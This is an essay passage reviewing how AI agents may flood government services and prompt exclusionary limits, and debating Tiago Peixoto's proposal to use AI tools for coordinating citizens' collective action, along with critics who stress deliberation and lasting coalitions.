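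The study can't show how common such surges are or how far AI caused them. Only 25 of the 84 cases have figures on volume over time, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT existed. Officials are also more likely to notice a strangely polished letter than a short form filled in by an agent, which may partly explain the absence of agents. The study did not record applicants' incomes.

Agents that act for people may be a luxury. The most capable ones cost money, whereas anyone can get a free chatbot to write a letter. For now, many agents can't get far even for paying customers. In *RADAR*, agents had to find out how to order a birth certificate online, up to the point of logging in. In all 166 countries, they scored lower on average at reaching the service than chatbots did at describing services. South Africa, for example, scored 8.44 for description and 3.33 for reach. The two scores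 come from different tests, so the size of the gap means little, but it was no smaller in richer countries. The agents did not try to get around blocks on bots, as some products might. The tests ended in May 2026, so newer models may do better.

### Why limits can shut people out

When one person's agent books an appointment, someone else loses that slot, whereas an agent that helps with a permit application takes little from others beyond an official's time. Burnes Center's *AI agents are coming for government*, about an experiment in Boston, lists agents that reserve scarce services among the dangers. In an interview published by the DeGroote School of Business in Canada, the interviewee warns that once agents give some people an advantage in online queues, others will feel they need one to keep up.

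A government facing a surge can quickly make it harder to apply by charging a fee, requiring a visit in person, capping the number of requests or closing the online form. Governments had taken such measures in 14 of the 84 cases. Australia, for example, considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests. Schmitz and colleagues expect these measures to work in most cases, but to disadvantage poorer and less digitally skilled people.

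Suppose a tax appeal has a one-in-five chance of winning £300, making it worth £60 on average. Preparing it takes an evening that most people value at £80, so few appeal. AI agents remove almost all of that work, appeals surge, and the council introduces a £40 fee. Someone with an agent and some savings still gains £20 on average. Someone with an agent but no savings can't risk £40 on a one-in-five chance. Someone without an agent must now pay the fee as well as give up the evening, despite having done nothing to cause the surge.

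Compulsory visits also put off people who can't take time off work. A cap on requests treats rich and poor more evenly, but it requires agencies to check who is applying and doesn't prevent a 4,000-page claim. Short structured forms would help keep claims short, and agencies could use AI to process routine cases, though redesigning a service can take years and many laws restrict automated decisions. In some cases a government could pay people automatically, without an application, as TNO Vector's *When AI floods government services* suggests, so there would be no queue for an agent to skip.

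That would work only where the government already knows who qualifies, and it would cost more. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions bases its benefit budgets on past take-up, Schmitz and colleagues note, and some governments knowingly keep procedures that put people off. A government that saves money through confusing forms would have to find that money elsewhere.

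## The proposal to use AI to organise collective action

A government that benefits from ignoring people has little reason to use better ways of hearing them. In *The Algorithmic Hand*, which the University of Southampton published on 14 November 2025, Peixoto looks for ways to make such a government face consequences for ignoring people. He proposes using AI to help large numbers of citizens work out what they want and then press for it together.

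Peixoto begins with similar hopes for earlier technologies, which came to little. In revolutionary France, a philosopher thought the optical telegraph, which relayed signals between towers, might let a whole republic talk as if in one living room. In 1919 the San Francisco Chronicle claimed the telephone would revive the spirit of ancient Athens, and in the 1990s Al Gore predicted a "new Athenian Age" online. Peixoto admits he may be making the same mistake.

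### What larger numbers are for

Deliberation works best in small groups, while referendums and open consultations reach many people but require little thought. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, calls this tension the central problem that AI-supported deliberation promises to address. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Bring Deliberation to the Masses?*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore gives a qualified yes. Peixoto had been hopeful too. According to his blog post *New publication*, his 2025 article with Spada suggested using AI-supported mediation to scale deliberation.

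In *The Algorithmic Hand*, Peixoto complains that advocates seldom explain the purpose of involving more people, and he lists seven possible benefits himself. More people would learn to deal with public issues, partisan hostility might fall, and fewer people would be excluded. A larger group would reflect the population better than a small assembly can, and would bring in more local knowledge. Outsiders might accept its conclusions more readily, and governments would find it harder to ignore.

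Peixoto says this last benefit, responsiveness, determines whether the others matter. Governments can reply politely, or adopt only the recommendations that suit them, without changing course. He thinks that if assemblies multiply while governments carry on as before, the appearance of renewal could weaken democracy further.

He expects scale to help because, other things being equal, a government should find a larger group harder to ignore. His own research gives some reason to doubt this. Some of the complaint platforms that he and Fox reviewed were heavily used but led to little action. The Irish Citizens' Assembly, which he holds up as a landmark, was much smaller than some of the exercises that failed. It had 99 members, and its proposals on abortion led to a change in the law after a referendum.

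### From agreement to pressure

Peixoto answers that doubt by arguing that people have more influence when many of them act together. In his account, deliberation first produces agreement on a demand. AI then makes it easier to coordinate by helping people find one another, choose when to act and divide the work. They call, donate or campaign at the same time, and officials who ignore them risk bad publicity or lost votes. If officials give way, people see that taking part works and do more of it. This last step resembles the pattern Sjoberg and colleagues looked for in pothole reports.

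Peixoto's main example is background checks for all gun buyers in the United States, which have broad support across the parties but have stalled politically. He blames institutions that follow the wealthy, citing Gilens among others. His proposal fits at least as well with another explanation, which is that many people who tell pollsters they favour background checks never contact a legislator about them, while a smaller number of opponents may do so persistently. Coordination tools could help those supporters speak up, but would do less about a legislator who depends on rich donors.

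Others still see the problem as a lack of capacity. The book *Reboot* (2026), excerpted on The Living Library, suggests that AI may finally let institutions hear, organise and act on public input at scale. That would help an overworked agency, but it would help less where legislators already know public opinion from polls, as they do on background checks.

Software could also mobilise people without deliberation, which Peixoto thinks would come close to manipulation. A campaign could send each supporter whatever message would get them to make a call, without any of them knowing who had chosen the target or why. When people deliberate first, they hear objections, revise their demands and settle some of their conflicts, and organisers have to justify their priorities in public. He concedes that deliberation doesn't remove the risk, because somebody still has to turn broad agreement on drug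 prices into support for a particular amendment, which gives that person a good deal of power.

Peixoto does not want discussion for its own sake. He writes that Rosa Parks could hardly have made worse use of her time than sitting on a randomly selected panel about segregation. He prefers the example of Ella Baker, a civil rights organiser whose community meetings combined political education with planning.

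### Three imagined tools

Peixoto describes three tools and says that none exists at scale. The first would find the best moment to act. It would use a language model to search legislative calendars, lobbying records, news and even weather data for openings such as a committee vote, then estimate how much difference extra effort would make. The British government already has a similar tool, Parlex, which uses past statements by members of parliament to predict how they will react to a proposal. Parlex serves officials, but Peixoto wants such forecasts for citizens.

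The second tool would record contributions such as donations, calls and doors knocked on. It addresses free riding, where people leave the work to others because they will benefit anyway. Many people will do their share if they see others doing theirs, so the tool might announce that 200 more calls by midnight would secure a field organiser.

The third would spot possible allies. Food-justice campaigners and environmentalists who oppose waste, for example, might both want to reform farm subsidies without knowing that the other group does too. The software would suggest a joint campaign, arguments that both groups could use, and terms for ending the alliance afterwards.

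Peter Levine's Civic Helpdesk, a more modest tool that is already available, uses AI to write agendas and recruitment messages for grassroots groups. It saves organisers some writing, but they still decide the strategy.

### What 5,000 calls would buy

To illustrate the first tool, Peixoto invents a forecast in which 5,000 more calls from constituents by Wednesday would raise an amendment's chance of passing from 32% to 47%. On average, each call would then add

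0.15 ÷ 5,000 = 0.00003

to the chance of success, or about one in 33,000. This is P in the formula R = P × B − C. If a caller values the five minutes at $2, the amendment must be worth about $67,000 to that person before the call pays off. An accurate forecast might therefore persuade a selfish supporter to stay on the sofa. The calculation is much kinder to people who care about others. If the amendment is worth $10 to each of a million people, one call adds an expected $300 in benefits.

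A real forecast would need records of many similar votes, including how many constituents called each legislator, when they called, which side they took and how the legislator leaned beforehand. Even good records could mislead, because campaigners may call most when they expect to win, and calls would then correlate with success without causing it.

An experiment could avoid this problem by choosing at random which amendments get the extra calls. To detect a rise from 32% to 47% by the usual statistical standards, it would need about 165 amendments with the calls and 165 without, which means 825,000 calls to test one forecast. Choosing individual legislators at random would require fewer calls, but researchers would still have to work out how changes in single votes affect the final result.

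The forecast could also go out of date as soon as people used it. Opponents could see the same opportunity and call legislators themselves. Legislators might also pay less attention to calls that software had prompted, just as a letter means less once it takes no effort to write. Easier coordination would then lead to more calls, each with less influence.

In *Openwashing by Architecture* (April 2026), Peixoto describes a related weakness in public data. A government can publish incomplete budget data that software can easily read, while keeping the fuller figures in dashboards that nobody can analyse independently. He argues that the gaps did limited damage when only a few developers and journalists used the data, because they knew enough to check other sources. He notes that with AI, millions of people could query the same incomplete data. A campaign tool that relied on it could prompt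 thousands of people to call and complain about an incorrect figure.

### Who would control the tools

Peixoto distrusts the obvious candidates to own these tools, because companies would try to make money from them, states might use them for control, and foundations would gain too much say over the agenda. He suggests cooperatives, boards that represent several groups, or public utilities instead. He also wants open-source models, disclosure of data and funding sources, and a way for communities to overrule a system or abandon it.

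Peixoto would make participation voluntary and collect as little personal data as possible, which is hard to reconcile with the contribution ledger. A hostile government would want a list of who helped organise a protest. Peixoto points to methods such as zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a claim without revealing the information behind it. A campaign might prove that 200 members had called without naming them, but it would have to give up some of the public recognition that he hopes will motivate people.

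His historical example is the telephone. In much of the rural American South in the early 1960s, long-distance callers had to go through an operator. Phone companies gave these jobs only to white workers, many of whom sided with the police or white supremacists. Operators routinely monitored or refused civil rights calls. Wide Area Telephone Service, or WATS, let an organisation make unlimited direct calls within a region for a fixed monthly fee. Groups such as the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee paid for lines that activists used to report violence and coordinate their response.

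The organisers suspected that the FBI was tapping their lines, and later investigations confirmed it. Peixoto argues that the lines stayed valuable because the movement decided who could use them and which incidents to act on. He concludes that control, rather than the technology, determined the outcome. The example supports him only in part. The technology also mattered a great deal, because direct dialling bypassed the hostile operators. And the movement controlled how it used the lines but not the network, so it could not keep the FBI out. A cooperative that ran its campaigns on a large company's language model would be in much the same position.

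Peixoto also fears that opponents will build such tools first, and better. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026), David Altman describes political players and advocacy groups already using AI to draft ballot initiatives, gather signatures and persuade voters. *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy* (2026) reports that AI speeds up the production of campaign material and can persuade people better than traditional methods. Neither account shows who gains most, since an advocacy group may be a corporate front or the sort of movement that Peixoto wants to help.

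### Who would pay

Funding is another obstacle. Peixoto observes that corporations spend billions on lobbying and public relations but do not fund citizens' assemblies on drug prices or bank regulation. Foundations and public bodies fund assemblies, but he thinks they prefer topics that threaten nobody powerful. Residents may discuss bike lanes, for example, while officials and companies settle public transport contracts in private.

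This is plausible, but he offers no count of assemblies by topic or funder. The Irish assembly shows that governments will sometimes let citizens discuss a divisive subject, although abortion law does not threaten the economic interests he has in mind. He would rather have fewer assemblies and use them for questions such as political donations, lobbying, voting systems and media ownership. He would link them to binding votes, which might also secure public funding. Reformers would already need power to win those votes, which he calls the "bootstrap problem".

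Peixoto also admits that people who study deliberation, himself included, find it easier to design technical systems than to build political movements, so imagining tools may displace the harder work of organising. If people rely on software prompts to decide when and where to act, campaigns may also fade as soon as the prompts stop. He therefore wants software to identify opportunities and organisers to decide tactics. He still thinks the idea is worth testing, and equates refusing to test it with accepting unresponsive government as inevitable. That comparison goes too far, since people can organise without AI, as the civil rights movement did.

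### Agreement without conversation

Much of the enthusiasm for AI-supported deliberation stems from an experiment by Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, published in Science in 2024 as *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They tested a Google DeepMind system called the Habermas Machine, named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that political decisions should rest on the better argument. Members of small groups each wrote a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model then drafted a set of possible group statements (32, for example). A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule picked the winner. Members criticised the winning statement, the system revised it, and they chose between the old and new versions.

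A round on one question took about 15 minutes. Participants endorsed the machine's statements more than those of human mediators, who needed several minutes for work the software did in seconds. Groups also ended up less divided, and the researchers found similar results in a demographically representative British sample. After participants criticised its statements, though, the system tended to give minority views more weight than their numbers warranted. It ran on Chinchilla, a small model by later standards, so current systems can probably write better statements. But the researchers didn't ask any government to act on the statements, and Peixoto sees government action as the missing half.

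In *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, the political scientists Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025) object that the participants never talked to one another, which they call "deliberation without citizens". They use "technosolutionism" to mean treating political problems as technical ones that a new tool can fix. They observed a European Union citizens' panel on virtual worlds in 2023, whose organisers gave members headsets to meet as avatars in a virtual European Commission. The headsets made participation harder for older and less technical members, and the session took place almost entirely by ordinary video call.

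Oleart and Palomo Hernández would put more effort into parties, trade unions and social movements, and Peixoto wants much the same. They differ mainly over AI tools. Peixoto hopes citizens can govern them. Oleart and Palomo Hernández stress that a few large companies own most AI, but they see promise in worker-owned technology, so an independent cooperative might meet their objection.

The journal accepted their article in September 2025, two months before Peixoto's paper appeared, so it is not a reply to him. *AI and Democratic Publics*, the essay by Farrell and Han (2025), came out even earlier. DemocracyNext, an institute that promotes citizens' assemblies, published its paper on AI and citizens' skills in July 2026, but the paper does not cite him. Peixoto cites the Habermas Machine experiment but not Farrell and Han's essay, the only one of these three works published before his.

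### The hours that hold a coalition together

Farrell and Han argue that democracy depends more on lasting groups whose members learn to negotiate with one another than on assemblies that meet once and disband. Their main example is ISAIAH, an organising group in Minnesota whose members include 46 Muslim centres and community organisations, 500 child-care centres, churches, students and rural white workers.

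In 2022 the US Supreme Court overturned the constitutional right to abortion. Progressive Christians in ISAIAH were furious, while the Muslim coalition, the Black barbershops and parts of the rural base supported the ruling. The groups stayed together after difficult discussions, and the next year they helped pass a large package of social legislation, even though their allies had only a one-seat majority in the state Senate.

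ISAIAH's organisers meet for four hours every other Monday, or about 100 hours a year each. Some of that time goes to the kind of coordination work that Peixoto hopes to reduce, but the former director says those hours kept the coalition from splitting. Peixoto's ally-spotting tool might have shown that mosques and child-care workers wanted some of the same laws. It is harder to imagine a temporary alliance suggested by software surviving the abortion ruling.

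Farrell and Han admit that most political groups do not work like ISAIAH, and they do not reject AI. They suggest that something like the Habermas Machine might help an existing coalition find common purpose. They worry more about microtargeting, in which campaigns send different messages to different voters, because it may win votes without giving people a reason to stick together. Peixoto's ledger could have the same effect, because it would send contributors tailored prompts.

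In DemocracyNext's paper *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about individual skills. They name seven capacities that deliberation exercises: self-reflection, reasoning, dialogue, vulnerability, collaboration, imagination and facilitation. They distinguish tools that leave people more capable once the tool is gone, as an abacus does for arithmetic, from tools that leave them less capable. They approve of how AI was used in Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg, where 40 assembly members deliberated in seven languages and received AI-assisted summaries that facilitators had checked. But they doubt that a session with the Habermas Machine counts as deliberation.

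Chwalisz and colleagues acknowledge that few of these tools have been properly tested, so they mostly reason about likely effects. They cite one study in which people who had used AI for as little as ten minutes did worse at maths and reading tasks once they lost access to it. They also explain unresponsive government differently from Peixoto, largely blaming poor decision-making processes and politicians who are unlike the public. Still, their test would suit his tools. A campaign could switch off the software after a year and see whether its members could still choose a target, find allies and get people to a meeting.
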